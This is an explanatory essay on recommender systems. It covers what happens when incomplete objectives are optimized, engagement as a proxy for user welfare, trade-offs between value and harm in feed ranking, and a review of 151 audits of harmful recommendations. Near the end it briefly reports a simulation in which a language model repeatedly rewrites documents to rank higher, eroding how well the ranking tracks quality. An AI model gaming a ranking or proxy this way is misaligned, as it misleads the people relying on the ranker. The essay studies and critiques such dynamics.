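Optimizing an incomplete objective can leave people better off than before if the omitted attributes can't fall far. Suppose the designer of the four-attribute recommender adds diversity to the objective and leaves out only well-being. The system ends with about 5.8 for each of the three listed attributes and zero for well-being. The total is 17.3, higher than at the start, although anyone who cares mostly about well-being would still object.

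The system may also be able to improve some attributes without worsening others, for example by removing scams from a feed. The theorem concerns what happens once no such improvements remain.

Finally, the system may not optimize hard enough to reach the damaging stage. In the table, stopping midway would have produced the best possible total. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar point in a different model: no matter how little information designers can give a system about what they value, some objective improves on the current state if the system's capabilities are limited enough. A ranking model that can only reorder about 500 candidate posts may be limited in this way, but platforms also adjust their ranking weights year after year, which adds to the optimization pressure.

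Including every attribute in the objective would not remove the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that the original model considers only objectives with missing attributes, although an objective could include every attribute and still be too simple. They then find conditions under which such an objective also leads to disaster. For example, suppose the recommender counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality ten times the weight of the other two. The attributes end at about 7.0, 7.0, 0.7 and 0.7, for a total of 15.5, still below the starting point.

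Cross and colleagues report a more encouraging result for people who are satisfied with many outcomes. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes and people consider 60 of them perfect. An objective would have to misjudge at least 61 outcomes before optimizing it was certain to produce the worst one. If people consider none of them perfect, one misjudged outcome can be enough. The result is only partly reassuring, because optimizing an objective may produce the worst outcome even when it isn't certain to.

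Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the system from changing anything outside its objective, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But in the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the system could not improve anything and the total would stay at 16. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each step, people include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. At first, these are revenue and engagement quality, which add about seven times as much per unit as the other two attributes. Midway, all four add the same amount per unit, and people should stop the system at that point.

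This works if the system doesn't waste resources, it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and they can observe the attributes missing from the objective. In the example, the designers left out well-being because it is extremely hard to measure. An occasional survey might be enough to guide a revision, even if it could never be used to rank individual posts.

### Behavior as evidence of value

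Platforms have far more data on what people do than on how they feel about it afterwards. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a platform sincerely tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips.

They describe each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and they treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. The user watches one item after another. The model has four quantities:

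- *v* is the average value of an item while the user still wants to watch.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more on reflection.
- *p* is the probability that an item carries the user on to the next one by impulse, which the authors call its moreishness.

As long as the user chooses to visit the platform at all, the averages for a session are:

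Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the part that impulse added. Here are two kinds of content with v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Partly regretted | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

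With the first kind, the user wants all five items and gains 2 from each. With the second, the user wants two items, gains 4, and then watches three more, losing 1 on each. The platform records an average of five items watched in both cases.

If the platform makes the second kind slightly more moreish, raising *p* to 0.8, the average session grows to six items and the user's utility falls to zero. If it raises *p* any further, the user stops visiting. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until people suddenly quit. Tracking retention would show that they had left, but users in this model keep returning as long as their utility is positive, so retention can't distinguish a utility of 10 from a utility of 1 either.

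Increasing moreish content can help users, up to a point, if that content is also more valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to utility when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They also show that engagement can be a poor guide even when users aren't impulsive. For example, a long series of tutorials may keep someone watching for an hour when a two-minute video would have solved the problem.

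They suggest that a platform use surveys to find out which situation it is in. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether satisfaction rises with the length of a session. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform shouldn't simply minimize regret, because people who never visit have no regret about using it.

The model assumes that users can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile. People who overestimate the benefit might keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioral data over-represent quick, emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

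### Temptation and the alternatives

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user gains from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. Users pick the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and they can also choose something outside the platform.

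In this example, with invented values, users give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying for an exam | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Recorded lecture | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Popular science show | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

A person whose alternative is gambling will ignore the lecture and gamble. The science show is just tempting enough to prevent that, so it is the best recommendation, with an enrichment of 4. But showing it to a student who would otherwise study lowers their enrichment from 8 to 4. The student is better off with the lecture, which they will ignore, or with no recommendation.

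Adding an item can also harm users. If the platform shows the cat video alongside the science show, both people choose the cat video and get an enrichment of 1. In standard models, an extra option never hurts users, because they can ignore it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, accounting for what the user might do instead. In simulations, this strategy beat ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the alternatives outside the platform were worse than its own content, ranking by clicks did better than ranking purely by enrichment, because it kept people away from those alternatives.

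A further test of the method used real film ratings from MovieLens, but it simulated the clicks and estimated people's temptations using the same model that was being tested. The theory suits services where people choose what to watch, such as YouTube and Netflix, better than social feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it. A platform would also need to know roughly how good its users' alternatives are, which it can't learn from clicks.

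Users might be able to correct the system themselves by ignoring content they expect to regret. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how hard this would be. In the model, users decide whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long they continue, and the algorithm maximizes the total time they spend.

Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but songs by a favorite singer hold their attention for ten minutes at a time and calm music for only four. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will favor calm music only if they refuse the singer's songs more than 60% of the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for people who plan far enough ahead. For everyone else, the algorithm keeps recommending what holds their attention longest.

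Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan. The "not interested" button on X could be such a signal because it carries a large negative weight. But the model assumes that users know when to send the signal and that the algorithm interprets it correctly, and few users ever use such controls.

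## How a trade-off arises inside one system

The models so far describe one person choosing among a few options. A platform has to fill a feed from hundreds of candidates, and how much value it loses by avoiding harm depends on whether the harmful candidates are also the valuable ones. If the cruelest posts are also the funniest, for example, the feed loses much of its value without them.

Cunningham, a data scientist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, built a simple model of how this trade-off arises. For a given user, each item in the pool has a score on several attributes, such as how likely the user is to comment on it or how trustworthy its source is. The system shows a fixed share of the pool, say a tenth, and the designer sets the weights on the attributes that determine which items are shown. The outcome is the average score on each attribute among the items shown.

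Changing the weights changes which items are selected, and so changes the average of each attribute. The best combinations of averages form the Pareto frontier, whose shape depends on how the attributes vary together across the pool. *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) proves that if two attributes follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to two quantities), the frontier is part of an ellipse.

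### Tight and loose frontiers

Suppose a platform wants both likes and comments. The table shows average likes and comments among the top tenth of posts, in standard deviations above the pool average.

| Correlation between likes and comments | Likes, ranking by likes | Comments, ranking by likes | Each, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.24 |
| −0.5 | 1.76 | −0.88 | 0.88 |

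When likes and comments have a correlation of 0.9, ranking by likes brings almost as many comments as ranking by comments (1.58 against 1.76). Cunningham calls this frontier "tight" because the system shows roughly the same posts whatever weights it gives them. When the correlation is −0.5, the frontier is "loose". The choice of weights then matters a great deal, because ranking by likes pushes comments well below the pool average.

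Because harm is something to avoid, the trade-off is small when value and harm are negatively correlated and large when they are positively correlated.

### The cost of reducing harm

Give each item a value *v* and a harm *h*, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the pool, with a correlation of *r*. The system shows the top tenth of items by the score

s = v − wh

where *w* is the penalty on harm.

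With no penalty, the average value of the items shown is the mean of the top tenth of a normal distribution. This equals the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share selected, or 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. Harm rises by *r* standard deviations on average for each standard deviation of value, so average harm is 1.755*r*.

With a penalty, the average of either attribute is 1.755 times its correlation with the score:

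Average value = 1.755 × (1 − wr)/√(1 − 2wr + w²)

Average harm = 1.755 × (r − w)/√(1 − 2wr + w²)

Average harm falls to the pool average of 0 when w = r. The score is then v − rh, the part of an item's value that its harm does not predict. Substituting r for w turns the expression under the square root into 1 − r², so average value becomes 1.755 × √(1 − r²). The fraction of value lost is 1 − √(1 − r²).

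| Correlation (r) | Harm, ranking by value alone | Value, with harm at the pool average | Value lost | Value lost if harm is only halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.67 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.76 | 56% | 21% |

The first reductions in harm lose the least value, because a small penalty only swaps items of nearly equal value. At a correlation of 0.6, the first half of the reduction loses 6% of the value and the second half another 14%. A platform that has never penalized harm can therefore start doing so with almost no loss of value, even if the correlation is high.

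Reducing a feed's harm to the pool average can still leave a lot of harm. If the pool is full of scams, the feed will be too. Suppose items in the pool have a mean value of 50 (standard deviation 10) and a mean harm of 10 (standard deviation 3), with a correlation of 0.6 between value and harm.

| Goal | Average value | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 67.5 | 13.2 |
| Harm at the pool average | 64.0 | 10.0 |
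| Harm one standard deviation below it | 55.5 | 7.0 |
| Lowest harm | 39.5 | 4.7 |

The 20% loss is a share of the 17.5 points that ranking by value adds over a random selection, so total value falls only from 67.5 to 64.0, or about 5%. Reducing harm well below the pool average loses much more value, and the feed with the lowest harm is less valuable than one chosen at random.

Plant and animal breeders use the same mathematics to choose parents for the next generation. They rank candidates by a weighted sum of traits, which *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) calls a linear selection index. *Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials with directional dominance* (Endelman, 2023) found a genetic correlation of 0.57 between yield and late maturity in 943 potato varieties and breeding lines.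 Selecting for yield and fry color therefore also delayed the harvest, so Endelman chose weights that held maturity constant. If yield were the only goal, holding maturity constant would reduce the gain by about 18%, according to the formula above.

On a frontier estimated from a real feed, the first gains in quality also reduce engagement only slightly. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied Reddit's largest politics community, measuring engagement by comments and quality by the credibility rating of an article's publisher. Moehring used Reddit's public code to reconstruct the ranking scores and compared posts just before and after they swapped places. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments.

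Moehring used these effects to model how people would comment under other rankings. Maximizing engagement with credible publishers would reduce total engagement by 5.0%. A compromise ranking would reduce it by 2.0% and still achieve more than half of the improvement in quality, raising the credible share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points. These figures are predictions from the model, not results from a trial of the new rankings.

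### Predicting retention from engagement and quality

Value in these examples could be anything a platform wants. Cunningham's main interest is retention, so the model includes an attribute called retentiveness, which is how much seeing an item contributes to a user's long-term use of the platform. No one can observe it directly, but a platform can estimate it from predicted engagement and predicted quality. With every attribute scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Cunningham's formula is:

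E[R | e, q] = [(a − bc) × e + (b − ac) × q] / (1 − c²)

- *R* is the item's retentiveness, and E[R | e, q] is its expected value given the two predictions.
- *e* is predicted engagement and *q* is predicted quality.
- *a* is the correlation between engagement and retentiveness.
- *b* is the correlation between quality and retentiveness.
- *c* is the correlation between engagement and quality.

The subtractions prevent double counting. For example, *bc* is the part of engagement's link with retention that arises only because more engaging posts differ in quality from less engaging ones. Dividing by 1 − c² adjusts for the overlap between the two predictions.

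Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is −0.3 (these values are invented). The formula gives engagement a weight of about 0.51 and quality a weight of 0.35. For the top tenth of posts, the averages are:

| Ranking | Engagement | Quality | Retentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement alone | 1.76 | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| By expected retentiveness | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Engagement falls by 23%, but quality and retentiveness both rise. A company that measures only clicks would see a large trade-off between engagement and quality. If it could also measure retention, it would see that quality and retention, the two things it cares about, had both improved.

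A positive weight on quality can improve retention even if high-quality posts are no better than others at retaining users on average. If *b* is 0 in this example, the weight on quality is still 0.13. Some posts get clicks by misleading people, so among equally engaging posts, the higher-quality ones do more for retention. If adding a quality term raises retention in an experiment, this shows that the term corrects for something engagement doesn't measure, but quality and retention may still be uncorrelated across the pool.

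### Low-quality and sensitive content

Cunningham separates two kinds of content that people often lump together as harmful. Low-quality content fails some objective test; for example, it has a misleading headline or links to a page full of ads. Sensitive content includes nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics, which may offend or do damage whether or not they are accurate. Both kinds often attract engagement, but demoting low-quality content tends to raise retention, while demoting sensitive content often lowers it.

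Low-quality content is engaging partly because dishonest publishers can choose the most enticing headline whether or not it is true, while honest publishers are limited to true ones. Cunningham expects people to keep clicking on intriguing headlines even if they learn to distrust those that sound too good, because some are true.

Sensitive content may get some of its engagement because the people who respond to it are more active. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines experiments on hard news with simulations. People with more extreme views engaged more actively, so a ranking that rewarded engagement moved the articles they liked higher. People with milder views then clicked on those articles too.

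The claim that quality helps retention has some published support, including tests at Facebook and YouTube and a recent test at Meta described in *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues. The claim about sensitive content rests mostly on Cunningham's experience inside the companies. The only study cited for it estimated that filtering the most toxic 7% of Facebook content cut the amount people consumed by 20%, and Cunningham thought the results looked odd.

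*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, a later version of that study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, reports that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced time spent and other kinds of engagement. This suggests that toxic posts hold attention, but time spent over six weeks doesn't measure long-term retention.

Cunningham's own summary of the correlations also fits awkwardly with the claim, because it lists sensitivity and retentiveness as uncorrelated. If they were uncorrelated and sensitive posts were more engaging than average, the formula would give sensitivity a negative weight. A mild penalty should then raise retention, and only a heavy one could lower it. A mild penalty would lower retention only if sensitive posts were more retentive than their extra engagement alone would predict.

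Even if Cunningham is right about the direction of the effect, its size may be small. Cunningham estimates that the effects on retention are typically 0.1% or less, while platforms often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderation. Platforms accept both the lost retention and the spending partly out of a sense of duty and partly because sensitive content causes trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators.

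Misinformation can either lower or raise retention. False claims disappoint readers who find out, which should hurt retention, but many concern vaccines, race or partisan politics and confirm what the viewer already believes. A platform may therefore improve retention by removing a fake celebrity story but reduce it by removing a false story about a party its viewers oppose.

### Correlations among the posts people see

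The frontier depends on correlations in the whole pool of candidates, which are distorted among the posts that reach a feed. Suppose a pool has 100 posts, with 25 for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality, so the two attributes are unrelated. The system shows every post that is high on at least one of them and leaves out the 25 that are low on both. Among the posts shown, all of the low-quality ones are engaging, but only half of the high-quality ones are.

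If engagement and quality are normally distributed and uncorrelated in the pool, and a system weights them equally and shows the top tenth of posts, their correlation in the feed is −0.71. Even a correlation of +0.5 in the pool becomes −0.33 in the feed. A penalty on harm has a similar effect. Only the most valuable harmful posts get through, so harmful posts look unusually valuable to anyone who studies the feed.

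Cunningham applies this warning to an internal Facebook analysis from 2019, which found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement. The leaked document does not make clear whether the analysis covered all available posts or only the ones people saw.

Ranked feeds use quality scores as well as engagement, so comparing one with a chronological feed doesn't isolate the effect of engagement either. The 2020 trial therefore can't show that engaging posts are trustworthy. Auditors see only what a system has selected, and a correlation across audits of different systems doesn't measure the relationship within any one of them.

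Most participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop still believed that the underlying relationship between engagement and quality was often negative. Many had found large negative correlations at their own companies, especially for political and health content and for posts reshared many times.

A study that did not depend on what a feed displayed found a much weaker relationship. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected more than 10 million posts with links to news sites, covering seven platforms in January 2024. They compared posts by the same user so that popular accounts would not skew the result. Posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than posts linking to the highest-quality ones. The pattern held on every platform, including Mastodon, which does not rank by engagement.

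But the standardized effect was only −0.011. If that were the correlation in Cunningham's model, raising quality to the pool average would barely reduce engagement. The true trade-off is probably larger, because likes on any one post depend heavily on chance, while a ranking system sorts by predictions that average out much of that chance. Mosleh and colleagues also rated whole news sites, which hides differences between articles on the same site.

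### Better classifiers

The calculation of lost value assumed that each item's harm is known exactly. Real systems estimate harm with classifiers, and a poor classifier means losing more value for the same reduction in harm.

If 2% of posts are spam, a classifier that has learned nothing else might give every post a score of 2%, while a perfect one gives spam posts 100% and the rest 0%. The average prediction is the same, but the better classifier's predictions are more spread out. In Cunningham's model, this extra variance moves the frontier outward, because the system can pick items it expects to be much better than average.

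If value and harm have a correlation of 0.6, a system that measures both exactly loses 20% of the value it gains from ranking when it reduces harm to the pool average. The loss rises to about 45% if the system still measures value exactly but its harm classifier picks up only a quarter of the variation in harm that value does not predict, because the system then has to reject many good posts that resemble harmful ones. If the system had no information about harm except its correlation with value, it could reach the pool average only by giving up the whole gain from ranking.

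A company can reduce harm by moving engineers to work on classifiers as well as by changing ranking weights. Cunningham argues that trade-offs are less strict at higher levels of a company, because a manager who can reassign staff has more options than an engineer who can only reorder posts. If executives give safety higher priority, most of the effect may come from changing what people work on. Cunningham supports this with a geometric sketch rather than a proof.

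### Where the model breaks down

The exact formula requires normal distributions, but moderate departures from them may not matter much. When Cunningham simulated several other distributions, some of the frontiers were egg-shaped but still fairly close to ellipses.

However, the model works poorly when harm is rare and either present or absent, as it often is. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* describes the same difficulty in breeding. If one pig in ten has a damaged tail, a breeder who looks only at tails can't rank the other nine. Likewise, a perfect scam detector would give every honest post the same score.

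A recommender can also eliminate rare harms with little loss of value. Suppose 2% of posts are scams, all spread evenly through the top tenth of posts by value, so that they fill a fifth of the feed. Replacing them with the next-best posts reduces the feed's advantage in average value over a random selection by only about 6% and brings harm from scams to zero. The normal model cannot represent this outcome because harm in that model has no zero point.

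The model also treats the pool as fixed, but creators respond to what a system rewards. *CHASE* (2026) simulates this with three language models. One ranks documents, another repeatedly rewrites them to rank higher, and a third judges their quality. Over the rounds of rewriting, the features that the ranking favored predicted quality less well, although the ranking system never changed. A correlation that a platform measures before changing its weights may therefore not last.

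Creators can also respond in helpful ways. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts. Cunningham believes that Facebook drove away good creators by letting copied content spread. If so, demoting copies would improve the pool of content as well as the selection from it. The frontier leaves out the improvement to the pool.

The last difficulty is the fixed share of items shown, which Cunningham acknowledges conflicts with treating retention as an outcome. People will spend less time on a feed they enjoy less. Suppose a platform cuts the average harm of a post from 4 to 3, and people then view 80 posts a day instead of 100. Average harm falls by 25%, but total harm falls by 40%, from 400 to 240. Total value may also fall, unless people find something better to do with the time.

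*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content that makes people spend more time there, even when users would be better off without it. In the model, a subscription service has no such incentive, because harmful content lowers what people are willing to pay. This result assumes that the value of the service to one user doesn't depend on how many others use it.

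## What 151 audits found about good and bad recommendations

Researchers outside a platform usually can't see its candidate posts or the scores it gives them, but they can audit it by classifying what it recommends under set conditions. In *8–10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2024) combined 151 audits to estimate how often recommenders suggest harmful content and how often they suggest content that counteracts it.

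The review of 151 audits focused mainly on harmful recommendations, but it also counted good ones wherever a study allowed it, citing Stray and colleagues' suggestion that avoiding "bad" may require defining "good".

### How the review worked

Between January and March 2023, Hilbert and colleagues searched seven databases for studies of recommenders and risks such as misinformation, extremism, discrimination and harm to children. They found 69 articles and searched their references for more. They had the most trouble finding studies that reported both what the researchers had started from and what the system then recommended. They also dropped some studies that lacked rigor or transparency. Five of the studies they kept had not been peer reviewed, so they reviewed those themselves.

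That left 33 studies. Thirty of them appeared between 2018 and 2023, and the others in 2012, 2015 and 2016.

A study can contain several audits, because testing three topics from two starting points gives six separate rates. YouTube accounts for 86 of the 151 audits, search engines for 21, Twitter for 15, Facebook and TikTok for 13 each, Amazon for 2 and Instagram for 1. Misinformation is the most common subject (67 audits), followed by political radicalization (38), harm to children (20), discrimination (14) and mental health (12).

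Every audit starts from a seed, such as a video, a search or a viewing history. Hilbert and colleagues labeled each seed and the resulting recommendations as bad, neutral or good. Suppose a researcher watches a flat-earth video and YouTube then recommends 100 others, of which 12 promote conspiracy theories, 20 debunk them and 68 are about something else. This audit would have a bad seed, a bad rate of 12% and a good rate of 20%. Of the 151 audits in the review, 50 had bad seeds, 80 had neutral ones and 21 had good ones.

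### What counted as good and bad

The original studies used their own categories, which the seven co-authors translated into these labels at weekly meetings. The co-authors published their reasoning for each study, so readers can check it. But because they discussed every case together, they couldn't measure how often they would have agreed working separately.

| What the study examined | Good | Bad |
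|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos on conspiracy topics | Debunks a theory | Promotes a theory |
| YouTube videos about vaccines | Pro-vaccine | Anti-vaccine |
| Autoplay after a children's channel | Preschool videos | Videos for adults |
| Political channels on YouTube | Mainstream channels | Extremist channels, or any step towards a more extreme one |
| Delivery of job ads on Facebook | Not coded | How far the audience's share of men or white users departed from the expected share |
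| Political diversity of news on Facebook | Not coded | The share of content that the algorithm filtered out |

In most of these audits, "good" means an item counteracts the harm under study. If YouTube follows a vaccine video with a concert the viewer loves, the concert counts as "other". A good rate of 24% therefore doesn't mean that viewers found 24% of the recommendations useful. They may have enjoyed many of the "other" items and ignored the debunking videos.

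Some labels also rely on a view of what benefits the public. In an audit of Google headlines about the 2020 US election, Hilbert and colleagues coded headlines that promoted trust as good and headlines that promoted distrust as bad. That seems reasonable for a fair election, but the same rule would also label headlines good if they reassured voters about a rigged election.

The "bad" labels are stranger. The problem with a job ad that Facebook shows mostly to men is who doesn't see it, and the ad itself may be fine. Content that Facebook filtered out never reached the user, so it is odd to count it as a bad recommendation. For two Twitter studies, the bad rate is the increase in a type of content when users switch from a chronological timeline to a ranked one. One study measured posts that matched the user's politics, and the other measured conspiracy-minded junk news.

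The same video can be bad in one audit and not in another. One study of YouTube sorted political channels into groups that included the "Alt-lite", whose members flirt with white supremacist ideas, and the "Alt-right", whose members promote fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate. An Alt-lite video counts as bad if it follows a milder channel, but as "other" if it follows an Alt-right one, because the viewer is moving toward less extreme content.

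A bad rate of 10% can therefore mean that one recommendation in ten was harmful, that ranking raised the amount of some content by ten points, or that an ad's audience was ten points away from balanced. The overall average combines these, so it is only a rough guide to how often people see harmful content. Hilbert and colleagues say they chose the words "good" and "bad" partly because such crude labels would discourage readers from expecting precision.

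### How often recommendations were bad or good

The mean rate of bad recommendations was 10.1%, and the median was 5.9%. About two-thirds of the audits had a rate below 10%, and seven found no bad recommendations at all. A few very high rates pulled the mean up, and three stood out:

- A 2016 study started from videos unsafe for children and found that 94.9% of the related videos on YouTube were also unsafe.
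- The Russian search engine Yandex returned pages promoting conspiracy theories 72% of the time when researchers searched for those theories.
- When researchers started from Ryan's World, a popular children's channel, and let YouTube's autoplay run, 58% of the videos were for adults.

Without these three audits, the mean falls to 8.9%. Trimming the extremes at both ends reduces it to 7.6%.

Every audit has equal weight in the mean, so an audit of the first ten Google results for searches about flu vaccines affects it as much as one based on data from 10.1 million Facebook users.

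In the audits that separated good items from neutral ones, the mean rate of good recommendations was 24%, and just over half had a rate between 9% and 38%. The paper gives the number of these audits as 62 in its methods but 50 in its results.

Hilbert and colleagues conclude that recommenders do more good than bad. In the audits that measured both, good items were more common on average. But most of those audits cover topics such as vaccines and conspiracy theories, where there is an obvious correction for a platform to recommend. The result may not hold for job ads or self-harm videos.

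### Platforms and types of risk

The review found no statistically significant difference in rates of bad recommendations between platforms or between types of risk. Hilbert and colleagues take this as support for treating recommenders as a single class of product, which a regulator could oversee as a whole.

However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the rates are the same. Search engines had a mean bad rate of 13% across 21 audits, and Twitter had one of 7.6% across 15. With so few audits, and rates that vary so widely between audits, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. Search engines may also look worse than they are, because researchers often typed in risky phrases such as "vaccines and autism".

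The way recommendations were delivered mattered more. The mean bad rate was about 12% for search results and autoplay, but about 6% for recommendations that researchers downloaded through a platform's data interface, or API. The overall difference among methods was statistically significant, but the test could not establish which methods differed. One of the YouTube studies found that API results are not personalized, so audits that rely on them may underestimate the bad rate for someone with a long history of risky viewing.

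### What the seed changed

If recommenders draw people deeper into harmful content, bad seeds should lead to more bad recommendations than good seeds. At first, the audits showed little difference. Without the three outliers, the mean bad rate was 10.5% from bad seeds, 8.1% from neutral seeds and 9.5% from good seeds.

The rate for good seeds depended heavily on four audits from the study of children's channels. These audits started from children's channels on ordinary YouTube, not YouTube Kids, and let autoplay run for 10 to 20 videos. The reported averages imply that about 35% of their recommendations counted as bad.

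| Seed | Bad recommendations | Bad recommendations without the four audits | Good recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10.5% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Good | 9.5% | 3.3% | 37.5% |

The difference between bad and good seeds became significant once Hilbert and colleagues removed the four audits. They argue that a children's channel on ordinary YouTube may not be a good enough seed to keep a viewer away from videos for adults.

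The decision is debatable because they made it after seeing the results, and a parent might care most about these four audits. But "videos for adults" includes anything made for a grown-up audience, such as cooking or news, so the four rates probably exaggerate the danger. The 3.3% figure is more believable for someone who starts with a debunking video than for a child.

The result for good recommendations is more robust. Good seeds led to more than twice as many good recommendations as bad seeds did, whether or not the four audits were included.

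Hilbert and colleagues describe these results as a downward spiral of bad recommendations alongside a larger upward spiral of good ones. "Spiral" is a strong word for these numbers, because about nine in ten recommendations after a bad video are not bad. Someone who starts at a bad video and keeps choosing recommendations at random has a 10.5% chance of a bad one at the first step. Based on these averages, the chance falls to about 7.7% at the second step, because by then they have probably moved on to something neutral.

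Real people don't choose at random, and recommenders use each person's watch history. Some users could therefore fall into a spiral even though the average user would not. The review can't identify those users because most of its data are snapshots of individual recommendations.

### Why platforms report much lower rates

If 8% to 10% of recommendations are bad, Hilbert and colleagues estimate that people who use social media for 150 minutes a day would receive about 10 to 15 bad recommendations daily if they watched one-minute videos. They would receive one or two if they watched four-minute videos and chose half of them without the algorithm's help. These estimates average about seven a day.

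Platforms publish much lower numbers. YouTube (2021) announced that 0.16–0.18% of views were of videos that broke its rules. At that rate, someone who watches 150 videos a day would see a rule-breaking one about every four days. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that the company sends reviewers a sample of videos that people have viewed. The rate excludes spam and live broadcasts, and its margin of error doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

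Meta publishes a similar measure, called prevalence, for each type of violation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026.

| Source | What counts as bad | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 audits | Recommendations the review coded as bad | Mostly recommendations from chosen seeds | 10.1% |
| YouTube, 2021 | Videos that broke any rule, except spam | Views | 0.16–0.18% |
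| Facebook, 2026 | Violent and graphic content | Views | 0.20–0.21% |
| Facebook, 2026 | Nudity and sexual activity | Views | 0.07–0.08% |
| Instagram, 2026 | Violent and graphic content | Views | 0.14–0.15% |

The average audit rate is roughly fifty times as high as the highest figure from a platform, but both could be accurate. Suppose 2% of a platform's views involve risky topics, and 10% of those views, but no others, are of bad content. An auditor who studies only the risky topics would report 10%, while the platform, counting all views, would report 0.2%. Hilbert and colleagues accept that their data overstate the typical risk because many researchers deliberately study risky topics and communities.

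Auditors' and platforms' figures also measure different things. A platform's figure leaves out videos that are misleading, extreme or bad for someone with an eating disorder but don't break any rule. An auditor might also count recommendations the user never clicked on, whereas YouTube's rate counts only views.

The rates of rule-breaking views that platforms report also depend on their rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the company tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the share of views that broke its rules. A rate can rise this way even if people watch the same videos, and a platform could likewise lower its rate by allowing more content.

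Changes in measurement have a similar effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and reports no actual increase in views of such content.

But some changes seem to be real. Violent and graphic content made up 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook at the end of 2024, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Its share had roughly tripled by the second quarter of 2026. Meta blamed the increase in early 2025 partly on its efforts to make fewer enforcement mistakes, and the 2026 increase on real-world events. The first explanation implies a trade-off, since a platform that removes fewer acceptable posts by mistake may also leave up more harmful ones.

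Counts of removed videos are even less useful as a measure of exposure. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, but most of them may have reached hardly anyone. In 2021, YouTube said it removed 75% of rule-breaking content before it had ten views.

### What companies know but don't publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies such as Snap and YouTube to produce risk assessments. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the two companies' 2025 assessments with internal documents and testimony from US lawsuits. Both companies had detailed data on how people used their products, but neither published what outsiders would need to judge whether its safety measures worked.

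Snap's assessment doesn't disclose how many teenagers or parents use Family Center, its main parental control tool. According to a court filing by the plaintiffs, fewer than 0.33% of Snap's teenage users were enrolled. YouTube's assessment lists bedtime reminders and prompts to take a break among its protections, but internal messages suggest the company never tested whether its screen-time reminders help people manage their use.

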